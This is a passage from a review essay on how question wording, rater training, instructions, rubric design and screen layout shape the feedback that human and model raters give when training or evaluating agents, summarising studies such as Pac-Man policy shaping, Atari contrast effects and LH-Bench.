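| Training, same game | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training, same game | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |

Displaying the figures raised the match by 20 to 27 points, while asking about immediate outcomes raised it by 10. The comparison is rough, because the displayed-figures experiment deliberately included many pairs on which the measures disagree, and its clips started from different squares. The experiment also has little bearing on ordinary practice, because a developer who could calculate the figures would already know the reward and would not need raters. The researchers present it as a proof of concept.

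Training for regret, which involved intensive practice with corrections, raised the match by less than seven points. A study with nine people per question had little chance of detecting the smaller effect of changing a few words. The failure of the decision-making question therefore does not rule out that wording can encourage raters to judge decisions.

The filters again affected the groups differently. In the training experiment, the researchers excluded 9 of 19 people from the comparison group and 9 of 19 from the group trained on partial return, but only 1 of 11 from the group trained on regret. Learning to calculate regret may have reduced exclusions by helping people understand the game. Whatever the reason, some of the gain could come from the uneven exclusions.

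### Training that did not carry over

Training would be more useful if raters could learn a standard in a simple game and apply it to a real task. The researchers tested a modest version of this, using a second game instead of a real task. Thirty people in three groups of ten learned the delivery game, and two of the groups also received training in one of the measures. All thirty then learned a new game in which a spaceship flies to Earth through asteroid fields and collects gold, with different rewards for each event, and rated clips of it.

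Training in partial return carried over to the second game, where the match rose by 26 points, but training in regret did not. The researchers suggest that calculating regret and then learning a second game was too tiring. On a scale from 1 (focusing was very easy) to 7 (very difficult), the regret group averaged 2.4 and the partial-return group 1.2. The difference was significant, but 2.4 is near the easy end, so fatigue is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

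A more plausible explanation is that regret is hard to calculate. People trained in regret rated their ability to calculate it at 4.6 out of 7, compared with 6.0 for those trained in partial return. Partial return involves adding up visible points, which works the same way in any game, but regret requires knowing the new map well enough to find the best possible continuation. The untrained comparison group also matched regret 72.9% of the time, so training had less room to improve the match. The researchers propose teaching people to judge regret by quick intuition instead of calculation, since untrained raters already come close to it.

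In the space game, the regret training still led to learned rewards that produced near-optimal behaviour more often, even though the answers didn't match regret measurably better than before. The same thing had happened with the question about decision-making. Unless both results are luck, they suggest that the average match with a preference model is an incomplete measure of how useful labels are.

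### Fitting raters to the algorithm

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* argues for changing raters' behaviour when it doesn't match what the training assumes. The usual response is to change the training instead, for example by replacing partial return with regret or with the weighted sums of *Preference Transformer*. But any formula will describe people imperfectly, because they differ from each other and have habits that are hard to model, and even a perfect description might be too complicated to train with. If a few words or half an hour of practice can make people judge by a simple formula, developers can keep using it.

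The argument applies mainly to agents that act over many steps. When raters compare single answers from a language model, the preference models usually make the same prediction, so moving raters from one model to another gains little. The researchers expect the approach to become more useful for language models as training covers longer tasks.

In the same study, people trained in partial return followed it much more closely than the comparison group, yet their labels produced worse rewards when training assumed partial return. The likely cause is the constant, which cannot be inferred from equal-length clips. Adding 50 synthetic comparisons between clips that reached the destination early and clips that did not improved the learned rewards for every group.

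Before that repair, training that assumed partial return did best on larger sets of labels from people trained in *regret*. The researchers think Knox and colleagues' account of mistaking advantage for reward may explain this. A developer who used the ordinary partial-return formula in this game would therefore have done better with raters who didn't follow its assumption. Getting raters to follow a formula's assumption is worthwhile only if the formula, the choice of clips and the labels together contain enough information about the goal.

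Raters may also disagree with the rule they are taught. After the training experiment, participants rated how often they agreed with it, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for partial return. People could match partial return three-quarters of the time while doubting that it picked the better path. In paid work that lasts weeks instead of minutes, such doubts might lead raters to drift back to their own standard, though the study did not follow anyone for that long.

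The researchers suggest that developers could collect separate labels for outcomes and decisions instead of choosing a single standard. In the lottery example, the outcome labels would show that winning is better than losing, and the decision labels would show that buying the ticket was a mistake. Together they would provide more information about the goal than either set alone. The training software would have to account for which question produced each label, and the questions would have to separate the two judgements more cleanly than the ones in these experiments did.

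### Expressing a goal or changing it

The researchers argue that influencing raters doesn't tamper with the preferences RLHF is supposed to learn, because it leaves people's goals alone and changes only how they turn those goals into choices. Someone who wants the van to earn as much money as possible can honestly give different answers about which clip collected more and which driver chose better, and both answers express that same goal.

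This distinction is secure in the delivery game because the researchers supplied the goal. They taught every participant the same values and used a quiz to remove many who had not understood them. They also considered whether their interventions had merely taught people the rewards better. If so, they argue, a single group's answers should have been the best fit for both partial return and regret. Instead, in the three original experiments, each measure best explained the answers of the group steered towards it. In the question experiment, the differences in loss that support this argument are small.

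The distinction is less secure when raters have no settled goal. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue that RLHF often records something other than genuine preferences. They cite decades of behavioural research in which people gave answers without holding an opinion, formed preferences on the spot from situational cues, or interpreted the same question in different ways. They consider these problems common in judgements about values, where asking a question may help create the preference it is meant to measure.

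Most people know before they see any clip that they do not want a robot to break a cup, but they may have no view on whether it should work quickly and noisily or slowly and quietly. Asking them which robot had "better immediate outcomes" could then lead them to choose the faster one because finished work is the easiest outcome to see, even if they had no existing preference for speed.

An experiment could test for this by measuring participants' goals separately from their ratings. After rating clips under different questions, participants could drive the van themselves or choose between complete trips. Partial return and regret rank complete trips the same way if chance plays no role and the trips start from the same place. If the groups rated short clips differently but made the same choices about complete trips, the wording changed only how they expressed their goals. The test would be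 informative only if the researchers had not taught participants the task's values in advance.

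## Experiments on the rater's role, silence and point of comparison

The wording experiments changed only the question raters were asked. Raters also have to decide when to say nothing, and whether their job is to teach the agent or only to judge it. If the instructions give no standard, they may compare the agent with the last one they watched. In most experiments on these choices, a person rewards or criticises one agent action by action, or gives it a score, which is simpler than comparing paired clips. The agents are basic by current standards, but the experiments are mainly about the people rating them.

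### When a rater stays silent

In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues found that raters with one key for good actions and another for bad ones pressed neither about 30% of the time. They also tested whether instructions could control what this silence meant.

The 26 volunteers first played Pac-Man, in which a character eats pellets in a maze while avoiding a ghost. They then watched recorded games that paused after each move so that they could judge it. After the volunteers had judged two recordings under open-ended instructions, the researchers gave 13 of them one new set of instructions and the other 13 a different set. Everyone then judged mirror images of the same two recordings, so the researchers could compare judgements of the same moves without the volunteers recognising them.

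| Instructions | Press "correct" | Stay silent | Press "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | For a correct action | Not mentioned | For a bad action |
| Silence means good | Only if sure the action was the best | If the action was reasonably good | Whenever Pac-Man could have done better |
| Silence means bad | If the action was reasonably good | If the action was not very good | Only if sure of a serious mistake |

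The learning method, called policy shaping, treats each key press as a verdict on the agent's choice of action and not on the situation that followed. It estimates the chance that an action is good from Δ, the number of approvals minus the number of disapprovals, and C, the share of verdicts that the rater gets right:

$$P(\text{good}) = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

Cederborg and colleagues set C at 0.7. Suppose Pac-Man can turn left or right at a junction and has learned no preference between them from its own experience. In the recording it went left once, and the rater pressed nothing. Nobody has judged a right turn, so the chance that it is good stays at 50%. The learner multiplies each action's chance of being good by its own preference for that action, then rescales the results so they add up to 100%.

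| How the learner reads the silence | Δ | Chance that left is good | Chance that Pac-Man goes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 1 | 70% | 58% |
| No information | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Disapproval | −1 | 30% | 38% |

If the same silence occurs three times, the chance of going left becomes 65% under the first reading and 13% under the last, even though the rater behaves identically under every reading.

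The researchers measured how useful each group's feedback was by averaging the learner's score over 1,000 practice games. They also tested a program that approved only the moves of one strategy that always wins. The learner apparently ignored silence for these results.

| Source of feedback | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Program with one winning strategy | 444 | 372 |
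| People, open-ended instructions | 462 | 413 |
| People told silence means good | 447 | 371 |
| People told silence means bad | 459 | 410 |

Telling people that silence meant approval made their key presses less useful. One likely reason is that most of the recorded moves were acceptable, so people who stayed silent about them withheld approvals the learner could have used. The published margins of error are too narrow because they count 30 training runs on one person's feedback as 30 independent results. The gap between the two groups with special instructions is only just significant on each board, by a rough calculation that allows for differences between people.

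When the learner interpreted silence, reading it as approval worked best, even for people who had been told that silence meant the opposite. This doesn't establish that people approve when they are silent, because the researchers had played the recorded games themselves, much better than a random player would. Marking every move as good also trained a better learner than marking every move as bad. With recordings of an agent that plays badly, reading silence as approval might do harm.

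### Teaching or only judging

Knox, Glass and colleagues (*How humans teach agents*, 2012) tested whether people judge an agent differently when they believe they are teaching it. Students watched an agent play Tetris and pressed keys to reward or punish each placement of a piece. The researchers told 27 of them that the agent was learning from their feedback, and told another 30 that they were critiquing a recording. The agent in fact learned from both groups.

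The groups gave feedback about equally often, and their agents cleared similar numbers of lines. On both measures, the data fitted "no difference" more than four times as well as a difference. Some researchers had expected teachers to stop giving feedback once the agent played reasonably well, and others had expected them to be more attentive, but the results supported neither prediction.

Changing the wording between this experiment and the next made feedback less frequent, as the researchers intended, though they compared two separate experiments instead of assigning the wordings at random. The first instructions told people to press a key "If it has made a good move" or a bad one. The second told them to press "If you feel it is necessary" to reward or punish the agent. The second wording also changes what silence can mean, since a rater may stay silent about an excellent move because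 the agent has clearly mastered it already.

In the second experiment, some agents deliberately played worse when feedback became rare. Across all participants, this did not significantly increase feedback, and these agents learned less well than those that always played as well as they could. Among people who had trained their agents successfully, feedback was somewhat more frequent when the agent played worse in response to rare feedback (p < 0.1). This weakly suggests that people respond to changes in an agent's performance as well as to each move.

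People may also use rewards to guide an agent instead of judging it. In Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal's *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), 18 people trained a simulated robot to bake a cake. The instructions described their messages as feedback, and the researchers said that people could not tell the robot what to do. Yet 15 of them rewarded an empty bowl or tray still on the shelf, which makes sense only as a hint to pick it up. About 70% of all rewards were positive, and most people already favoured positive rewards in the first quarter of training, well before the robot behaved correctly. They also gave more rewards per action as training continued. Interviews suggested that they had noticed the robot was learning and felt encouraged.

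These teachers were trying to influence the next decision rather than judge what had happened or how good the last decision was. The Atari raters did much the same when they rewarded play they thought would help the agent.

Newer work shows people giving up money to teach AI systems. It uses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection leaves both with nothing. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (2023), Treiman, Ho and Kool used the game to test whether people behave differently when their choices train an AI system, and whether they still do so when the training brings them no benefit. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024), they report five studies in which people changed their choices to teach an AI system the habits they wanted it to have.

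According to WashU Arts & Sciences, the researchers' faculty, each of these five studies had roughly 200 to 300 participants and payouts of $1 to $6. People who believed they were training an AI system were more likely to hold out for a fair share, even at a cost to themselves. They kept doing this after the researchers told them their decisions no longer trained anything.

The Tetris experiment found no effect of a teaching role, probably because a teacher and a critic of Tetris both want completed lines. In the ultimatum game, the lesson a person wants to teach can conflict with the choice that pays best. Raters of agents can face a similar conflict. Someone who dislikes reckless driving may mark down a risky but successful overtake, even if the instructions say to judge only the result. But participants in the ultimatum game made their own choices rather than rating an agent's, so the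 studies do not show how often this happens in rating work.

### The agent that came before

*Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment* (Ramesh, Liu and colleagues, 2020) tested for contrast effects, in which people judge something as worse after seeing a better example and better after seeing a worse one. Its six experiments each had 150 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants watched complete Atari games and rated the agent from 1 ("terrible") to 5 ("excellent"). They received no guidelines for choosing a rating, and the researchers hid the game's score in most of the experiments.

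One group first watched a weak agent and another watched a strong one, then both rated the same agent of moderate skill. A comparison group rated the moderate agent without seeing another agent first. The researchers excluded people who incorrectly answered questions about the task or the game, which left 31 to 41 people in each group.

The next table expresses their test statistics as the probability that a randomly chosen person from each group rated the moderate agent higher, or lower, than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group, with ties counted as half. If the earlier agent had no effect, every figure would be about 50%.

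| Game | Higher rating after a weak agent | Lower rating after a strong agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 66% | 66% |
| BeamRider | 67% | 63% |
| Breakout | 69% | 64% |
| Pong with the score visible | 73% | 55% |

With the score hidden, all six differences were statistically significant. The comparison group rated the moderate agent first and the other groups rated it second, but order alone could not have raised ratings in one group and lowered them in the other. When the researchers used a more skilled target agent in Pong, the effects narrowly missed significance. They suspected that people could hardly tell this agent from the strong one.

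An agent's skill changes during training, so the same behaviour could earn a high rating early on and a low one later. Ramesh and colleagues simulated this by shrinking the rewards as an agent's best score rose. In the worst cases, agents' final scores were about 98% lower than those of agents trained on the normal reward. But the researchers chose how quickly the rewards shrank rather than estimating it from people's ratings. Some of the milder versions did no harm, and in BeamRider one of them more than doubled the final score. The experiments with people are therefore much better evidence that the bias exists than the simulations are of how much it harms training.

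Showing clips in pairs gives raters a point of comparison on the screen, so it may reduce the influence of agents they saw earlier. The 2020 experiments used only single ratings, so they could not test this.

### The rater's own success

Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023), in *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, reanalysed two experiments in which a simulated robot searched buildings and advised people whether to put on protective gear before entering. Within each condition, the robot made the same correct and incorrect recommendations to everyone, so people's results differed because of when they chose to follow or ignore it. Afterwards, participants rated the robot's ability, benevolence and integrity on seven-point scales.

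People who had made more correct choices rated the robot as more benevolent, even after the researchers controlled for the experimental condition and how often people had followed its advice. Each additional correct choice was associated with a benevolence rating about 0.13 points higher in the first experiment (199 people, 24 choices) and 0.10 points higher in the second (159 people, 45 choices). The researchers found a link between correct choices and integrity ratings only in the first experiment, and the evidence for a link with ability ratings was weak.

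A correlation like this has several possible explanations. Success may have put people in a good mood, or those who did badly may have preferred to blame the robot. People who understood the robot better may also have made better choices and liked it more. The questions were vague enough to allow such influences, since "The robot is concerned about my welfare" does not refer to anything specific the robot did. Gurney and colleagues suggest telling people in advance what they will rate, which might direct their attention to the relevant evidence, but they did not test this.

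### Partial credit in a card game

When raters answered narrower questions about single actions, their own success made no difference. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies* (2025), Georgiou, Wang and colleagues had 36 people score a robot playing the card game Set. Players look for three cards that are either all the same or all different on each of four features (number, shape, colour and filling). Every board had 12 cards and exactly one correct answer.

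Participants first tried each board themselves and then saw the answer. They scored each of the robot's attempts from 1 ("very poor") to 10 ("excellent"), without instructions on how to choose a score. They failed to solve 60% of the boards, but the time they needed was almost uncorrelated with the scores they gave (correlation 0.03). Seeing the right answer before each judgement may help explain the low correlation, as may the robot's lack of influence on their own results. The building search differed in both respects, so it's unclear which mattered.

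The participants disagreed about partial credit. Suppose the robot picks two cards from the correct set and a third that breaks the rule on every feature on one attempt. On another, it picks three wrong cards that satisfy the rule on three of the four features. The first attempt has more correct cards, but the second shows a better grasp of the rules. Georgiou and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to the two kinds of success. Nine people gave measurable credit only for correct cards, seven only for satisfying the rules, and 20 for both.

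To test what a model would learn from these standards, the researchers used each person's estimated weights to score ten million simulated boards, then trained one neural network per person on the resulting scores. On new boards, the networks found the correct set 62.9% of the time on average, ranging from 3.2% to 100%. People who said they knew machine learning or the game well did not produce significantly better networks.

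All these standards give the correct set the highest score, so a network that learned any of them perfectly would always win. The differences must come from how easily a network can learn each one. Scoring by the rules is probably easier to learn from because a network can check the rules by looking at the three chosen cards, but to count the correct cards it must first solve the whole board. The networks trained on smoothed versions of people's standards, not on their actual scores, and the standards might rank differently with another type of network. Still, developers who let raters decide how to give partial credit can get consistent, sensible scores from which a learner learns almost nothing.

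### Stating the point of comparison

Instructions could replace these private standards with a stated one, such as "compared with perfect play" or "compared with its last attempt". None of these experiments randomly assigned raters to those two wordings, but several tested something similar.

The Pac-Man instructions that treated silence as approval came close to asking people to compare the agent with perfect play. They told people to press "bad" whenever Pac-Man could have done better and "correct" only for the best action. This group's key presses were the least useful of any human group's, but the instructions also changed the meaning of silence, so the stricter standard may not be the cause. In the delivery game, training people to judge by regret, which also compares the agent with the best possible play, only slightly changed their answers.

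The program in the Pac-Man study applied such a standard strictly, and its feedback was less useful than feedback from people given open-ended instructions. It compared every move with a single winning strategy and marked down any that differed, including moves that would also have won. Human raters could make the same mistake if the instructions showed them only one example of ideal play. An instruction to compare the agent with perfect play should make clear that there may be several good ways to play.

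*Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (Li, Hung and colleagues, 2013) comes closest to testing the effect of comparing an agent with its last attempt. Over a week, 51 participants trained Tetris agents online whenever they liked. One group saw a chart of the lines cleared in the current and earlier games, another saw a chart of the agent's uncertainty about its moves, and a third saw no chart.

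| Chart shown | Feedback compared with no chart | Lines cleared per game after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 926.5 |
| Agent's performance | 165% more | 1,241.8 |
| Agent's uncertainty | 390% more | 645.1 |

People who saw the performance chart trained their agents for longer, and those agents cleared about a third more lines, but the difference in lines could easily be chance (p = 0.267). People who saw the uncertainty chart gave the most feedback and produced the worst agents, though that difference was not significant either. Li and colleagues suspect that people tried to improve whichever measure they could see, so those who saw the uncertainty chart gave feedback to shrink its bars rather than to improve play. Nobody told participants to judge moves against earlier games, so the study shows more about how a visible record affects people's effort than about how it affects their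 standards.

Showing the score in Pong did not remove the contrast effect either. The effect remained strong after a weak agent, but was smaller and no longer significant after a strong one (p = 0.0687). Raters could see how many points the agent won, but still had to decide how many deserved a "good". An instruction that tied each rating to particular scores would be a fairer test.

The best point of comparison also depends on how the agent learns. If a Tetris agent clears 12 lines, a rater comparing this with its last attempt would call it better if that attempt cleared 10 lines and much worse if it cleared 500. A reward model given only the current game would then receive opposite labels for the same play. Comparing every game with perfect play avoids the contradiction, but both 10 and 12 lines would count as terrible, and a beginner agent would learn little from the difference. Ramesh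 and colleagues point to existing learning methods designed for feedback that depends on the agent's current behaviour. "Compared with its last attempt" could be a sensible instruction for such a method, but a poor one for an ordinary reward model.

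## Experiments on rubric wording and agreement between raters

Raters who are told what to compare an agent with don't have to choose their own comparison, and a rubric is meant to replace the other standards they would choose for themselves. Better wording can make raters agree more often, but they may still agree on the wrong answer. Most recent tests on agents used language models as raters, which cost much less than people, but agreement among models is not evidence that people would agree.

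### Criteria tied to observable events

In *LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026), coding agents turned designs from Figma, a design program, into working web pages. Three model raters, versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT, read the record of each agent's actions and scored how the agent went about the task. They scored the same 92 runs under two rubrics.

A language model wrote the older rubric, which had eight criteria and general score labels running from "Inadequate" to "Expert". Human experts wrote the newer one, which had four criteria and named the events that separate one score from the next. For example, a rater can check the record to see whether the agent created a file of shared colours and fonts before it built the parts of the page. To judge whether the agent "planned well", however, a rater must first decide what good planning looks like.

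The table shows how closely each pair of model raters agreed. The figures are a form of kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones, so a disagreement between scores of 1 and 5 counts 16 times as much as one between 4 and 5.

| Pair of model raters | Eight model-written criteria | Four expert-written criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.31 | 0.52 |
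| Claude and GPT | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Average | 0.46 | 0.60 |

Almost all of the gain in agreement came from the two pairs that include Gemini. Claude and GPT agreed about equally well under both rubrics, so the new wording mainly brought Gemini's ratings closer to theirs. A clearer label does little to increase agreement between raters who already read the vague one the same way.

The rubrics differed in author, number of criteria and score labels, so the comparison cannot show which change helped, but the differences in agreement among the four expert-written criteria offer a hint. Agreement was highest, at 0.67, for checking the build, where a high score requires that the agent opened a preview and fixed something it saw there. It was lowest, at 0.34, for the structure of the page's components, where raters must judge whether the agent planned its components in advance and covered every variant.

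### Agreement on the wrong ranking

Gupta and Chandwani also had a human expert make 135 side-by-side comparisons of finished pages. The expert did not know which agent had built each page. The next table shows the results alongside the model raters' scores for build checking, the criterion on which those raters agreed most.

| Agent | Build-checking score, model raters (1–5) | Runs with a preview | Comparisons won, human expert |
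|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 2.97 | 5 of 34 | 56.8% |
| Claude Code | 3.21 | 30 of 32 | 55.1% |
| Gemini CLI | 3.45 | 30 of 30 | 31.1% |

The two rankings are exactly opposite. It is easy to verify whether an agent opened a preview. Codex seldom did, yet the expert liked its pages as much as Claude Code's and more than Gemini CLI's. The model raters agreed least on component structure, but they ranked Gemini CLI last on it, as the expert did. Three agents are far too few to establish a general pattern. The preview criterion may be a fair measure of how carefully an agent checks its work, but it would be a poor substitute for judging the page.

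Averaged over all four criteria, the model raters also placed Gemini CLI last. But on single runs, their agreement with the expert was close to chance, with a kappa of 0.06 for the scores based on the agents' actions. Another model rater scored the finished pages separately, and its kappa with the expert was only 0.08, so the difference between judging actions and judging results does not fully explain the low agreement. Because there was only one human expert, we also cannot tell how well a second person would have agreed with the first.

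### Checks in a fixed order

A rubric can also specify the order in which raters answer its questions. *EGO2ACT* (Irawan, Parlambang et al., 2026) tested this on short videos of a hand doing household tasks, some filmed by people and others produced by video-generation models. No agent chose the actions in the generated videos, but judging them resembles judging clips of a robot arm.

For each step of the task, such as putting a toothbrush in its case, raters answer up to three questions. Does the hand start on the right object? Does it carry out the main action? Does the object end up in the required state? Raters stop at the first "no", and the score is the number of "yes" answers. A separate physics rubric works the same way with four questions: whether objects keep their identity and number, whether something visible causes them to move, whether the movement is physically possible, and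 whether the result stays in place.

In a pilot study, people answered every question and gave each video overall ratings for task completion and physics. Irawan and colleagues then recalculated the rubric scores under different rules. The table gives the average distance between those scores and the overall ratings, so lower is better.

| Scoring rule | Task, 28 videos (scale 0–3) | Physics, 24 videos (scale 0–4) |
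|---|---|---|
| All questions, stopping at the first "no" | 0.292 | 0.432 |
| First question removed | 0.497 | 0.922 |
| Last question removed | 0.331 | 0.438 |
| All questions, counting every "yes" | 0.306 | 0.777 |

Suppose a second toothbrush appears from nowhere, and the hand then moves it naturally. Under the strict order, the video fails the first physics question and scores 0. It would score 3 if every "yes" counted, and 4 if the first question were removed, because a removed question counts as a pass. Someone giving an overall rating would probably consider the extra toothbrush a serious fault, so the strict order comes closer to their judgement.

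The large effect of the first question is partly arithmetic, because removing it can raise a score by as much as the whole scale, while removing the last question can raise it by only one point. Nobody rated the videos again under the altered rules, so the results support a way of combining answers but do not show that people would answer differently, or agree more, under another rubric.

Irawan and colleagues ran a similar test with a model rater on a separate, larger set of videos. When every "yes" counted, the model's final scores rose by 6.8 points out of 100, and their correlation with human ratings fell from 0.69 to 0.65. People who used the ordered rubric on this larger set agreed fairly well with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa corrects for chance agreement, was about 0.69 for the task and 0.70 for physics.

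The model rater's scores were consistent but not accurate. Its final scores from two runs on the same 354 videos correlated at 0.89, but it rated videos about 15 points higher than people did, and 24 points higher on physics. To find out which errors it missed, the researchers damaged 30 genuine recordings in known ways. The model lowered its physics score for 55% of the videos in which objects appeared doubled, but for only 7% of those with a 1.5-second gap and 10% of those with two segments in the wrong order. It started from 24 frames spread over the whole video, so a short gap looked much like the normal interval between frames.

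This kind of test measures validity more directly than agreement does, because the researchers know the right answer in advance. It would work equally well with human raters watching robot clips. A team could insert clips with a hidden collision or a missing step, then check whether the rating instructions led people to notice these flaws.

### Adding examples and rewording criteria

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, tested smaller changes to criteria for research agents, which search the web and write long reports. People wrote 2,593 criteria for 101 requests, and nine experts judged 303 reports against them. The researchers measured how closely a model rater's verdicts matched the experts'.

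They measured agreement with the macro F1 score. For each verdict, it combines the share of the model's uses of that verdict that the experts agreed with and the share of the experts' uses that the model matched. These results are then averaged over all verdicts, and a score of 1 is a perfect match. The table gives the scores for verdicts of "satisfied" or "not satisfied".

| Reports written by | Criteria without examples | Criteria with short examples | Criteria reworded by a language model |
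|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's agent | 0.696 | 0.724 | 0.508 |
| Google's agent | 0.733 | 0.760 | 0.564 |
| OpenAI's agent | 0.709 | 0.721 | 0.528 |

Adding a few examples in brackets raised agreement by one to three points. With a third verdict, "partially satisfied", the gain was two to four points. These gains are small, but examples take little effort to write. They also carry the anchoring risk that Kaufmann and colleagues described.

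The automatic rewording, which added qualifiers and further examples, lowered the match between the model rater and the experts by 19 to 22 points. Sharma and colleagues suspect that it changed the criteria's meaning and emphasis. For example, a criterion might ask whether a report compares the costs of two products, while the longer version asks whether it "thoroughly compares purchase, running and disposal costs". A report that compares only purchase prices would pass the original but fail the longer version. If the experts judged by the original, a model rater using the longer version would disagree with them even though both wordings are clear.

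The fall in agreement is therefore better evidence of a change in what the criteria measure than of confusion. Developers who let a language model polish their rating instructions risk the same change. They can check for it by applying the old and new versions to the same reports and reading the cases where the verdicts differ.

The scores for criteria with examples are identical to those the study gives elsewhere for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the comparison seems to use only one model as a rater. It measured agreement between that model and people, so it does not show whether examples help people agree with one another.

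### The number of rating levels

Studies seem to conflict on how many levels a rating scale should have. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, agreement between model raters and experts was 0.72 to 0.76 with two levels but only 0.53 to 0.57 with three. Gupta and Chandwani tested a model rater on educational videos made by agents. Its preferences between pairs of videos matched those of human experts 52.0% of the time with a five-level scale and 46.5% with a three-level scale.

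The studies counted different things. Sharma and colleagues counted matching verdicts, which become rarer on scales with more levels even if the raters' opinions stay the same. Suppose two raters' impressions of a clip always differ by a tenth of the scale, and each rater picks the nearest level. Their answers differ whenever a boundary between levels falls between their impressions. This happens about 10% of the time on a two-level scale, which has one boundary, about 20% with three levels, and about 40% with five.

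However, each disagreement also becomes smaller as levels are added. A disagreement covers the whole scale with two levels, half of it with three, and a quarter with five. The average gap between scores is a tenth of the scale in every case. A study that counts exact matches will therefore favour scales with fewer levels, even though their scores are no closer together.

Chance explains part of the difference between the two-level and three-level scores. If all verdicts are equally common, random answers would get a macro F1 score of about 0.50 with two levels and 0.33 with three. Rescaled so that random answers score 0 and perfect answers score 1, the results are roughly 0.43 to 0.52 with two levels and 0.29 to 0.35 with three. The two-level scale still does better, but by a smaller margin. Sharma and colleagues produced the two-level results by merging "partially satisfied" with "not satisfied",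 so they tested a different way of counting the same answers rather than a different question.

Gupta and Chandwani instead asked which of two videos scored higher, and a coarse scale produces too many ties for that purpose. Moving to a five-level scale cut the model rater's ties by 49%. It also narrowed the margins of error by 26% to 38%, while the gap between the best and worst agents shrank by only 9%.

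Neither choice changed the ranking of agents in these two studies. Two levels suit a check that an agent must either pass or fail, such as whether it deleted the wrong file. A finer scale is more useful for ranking agents that all do reasonably well. The ordered questions in *EGO2ACT* are a good compromise because they produce a scale of four or five levels from "yes" or "no" answers. But these comparisons all used model raters, and people may find a fine scale harder to use consistently over a long day.

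### Inviting or forbidding personal judgement

The experiments that best isolate the effect of written instructions on human raters come from research on language. They used short texts, whereas agents have to be judged over many steps.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20. Everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group answered a question about their own feelings. The other two answered a question about whether the post met the criteria for hate speech, one with detailed guidelines and the other with only a short definition. The table gives the average agreement between people and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

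| Question and guidance | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Asking raters about criteria instead of feelings made no visible difference by itself. Raters who had only the short definition disagreed about the same kinds of posts as raters who gave their personal opinion, and probably fell back on their own views. The detailed guidelines produced nearly all of the agreement. An instruction such as "judge objectively" may therefore have very little effect unless raters also learn how to decide difficult cases.

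The agreement and kappa figures imply that people gave the less common of the two answers about 20% of the time in the groups without detailed guidelines and 17% of the time in the group with them. The guidelines greatly changed how consistently people picked out the same posts, but a developer who looked only at these percentages might conclude that the guidelines had little effect.

A kappa of 0.78 shows that people can apply a shared definition, but the definition could still be wrong. Someone who rejects it would consider many of the labels consistently wrong. Even detailed guidelines have gaps that raters must fill with their own judgement. Röttger and colleagues cite earlier work in which specially written prompts reduced but did not eliminate racial bias in hate-speech labels.

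### The same definitions in five layouts

Ratings can shift even when the definitions stay the same. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 people label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. They gave everyone the same definitions and examples but randomly assigned each person to one of five screen layouts.

| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
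|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen, tick any that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

People found hate speech in a quarter more tweets under the fourth layout than under the first. The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect this layout is also the most common, because it takes the fewest clicks. Survey researchers have long known that people look for an answer that is good enough, and leaving a box empty is the easiest answer to give.

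The researchers also compared the majority labels that tweets received under each layout. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language and from 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech. Different people labelled the tweets under each layout, with only three people per tweet, so some of this disagreement would have occurred even with identical screens.

Language models trained on the five sets of labels also differed, though their predictions for hate speech agreed more closely than the labels had, with an alpha between 0.75 and 0.84. Training on thousands of examples probably averages out many individual quirks, but it cannot remove the effect of a layout that discourages all raters from reporting problems. If the result carries over to agents, a team that gives raters one list of possible mistakes to tick will record fewer mistakes than a team that asks about each one separately.

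### Facts and rule violations

Rubric writers also choose between asking raters what happened and asking whether it broke a rule. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) address this choice in *Judging facts, judging norms*, and conclude in the subtitle that training models to judge people "requires a modified approach to labeling data".

The same distinction applies to agents. Suppose a robot must keep its arm behind a yellow line while people are nearby, and it reaches across the line to catch a falling knife. Raters asked "Did the arm cross the line?" will all say yes, but those asked "Did the robot break the safety rule?" may say no because they excuse the reach. If developers treat every "yes" to the first question as a violation, the reward model will give the rescue a low score, even though many raters would have approved of it.

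Raters probably agree more when they are asked factual questions, but the difficult judgement then falls to whoever turns their answers into rewards. This can help, because the designer can write down the exceptions once instead of leaving hundreds of raters to invent their own. It works only if the questions cover the facts the exceptions depend on, such as whether a knife was falling.

### Rewriting a criterion for a game agent

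BeamRider, the shooting game from the 2017 study, offers a simple example of what an observable criterion gains and loses. A vague criterion might be:

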